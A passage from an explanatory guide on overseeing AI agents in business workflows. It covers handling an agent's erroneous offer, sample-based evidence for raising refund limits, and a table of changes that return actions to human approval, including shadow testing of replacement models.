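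The decision in the last step depends partly on whether the customer has acted on the offer. Someone who renewed because of the €50 relied on a wrong answer, like the passenger in the Air Canada case, and the company should usually honour the offer. It has a better case for withdrawing the offer from people who haven't acted on it, though consumer law may still require the company to honour it. If the company corrects the error quickly, fewer customers will have relied on it. When the amounts are small, honouring the offer for everyone may cost less than arguing about it.

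Before the company restarts the workflow, it should find the cause and add the case to its test sample.

### Loosening limits and bringing reviewers back

Customers report so few errors that weeks without complaints are not a good reason to loosen a limit. The company first needs someone to check a sample of the model's output.

Suppose the company wants to raise the limit for automatic refunds from €90 to €150. With the earlier figures, reviewing a €150 refund stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 2.4 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, the company needs a random sample of 124 refunds with no errors, or about 200 with one. The sample should come from refunds between €90 and €150, since larger claims may be more complicated than the small ones the agent already handles. The model, prompt and data should also have stayed the same throughout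 the sample, and the stop control should have worked in a recent test.

Loosening one limit at a time is safer because the company can tell which change caused any trouble. Letting an agent take more steps without a check also loosens a limit. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 percent accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the system would complete all 20 steps correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

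Evidence collected under one set-up may not apply to the next, so some changes should bring back review automatically.

| What changed | What the company does |
|---|---|
| **The vendor replaces the model** | Pauses the trigger and has employees approve actions until the new model passes the saved test cases |
| **Someone edits the prompt, a price list or another reference file** | Reruns the test cases and has employees approve the first actions |
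| **The data change, for example with a new language or a much larger database** | Has people check a fresh sample from the new data |
| **A campaign reaches its stop rule, or an agent reaches a cap without a known reason** | Returns that action to human approval until someone finds the cause |

The third row covers Yue's case, where the model and instruction worked until she connected a bigger inbox. The change in the first row is the easiest to miss because Customer.io replaces the model automatically. The company can have software compare the model's name in the log with the one it approved and pause the trigger when they differ.

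If both models are still available, the company can first run the new one in "shadow", a release stage that *Beyond Training* describes. The new model labels the same messages as the old one, but its labels don't trigger any action. Employees then read the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Once the new model has passed this review, its first campaign goes to 500 customers.
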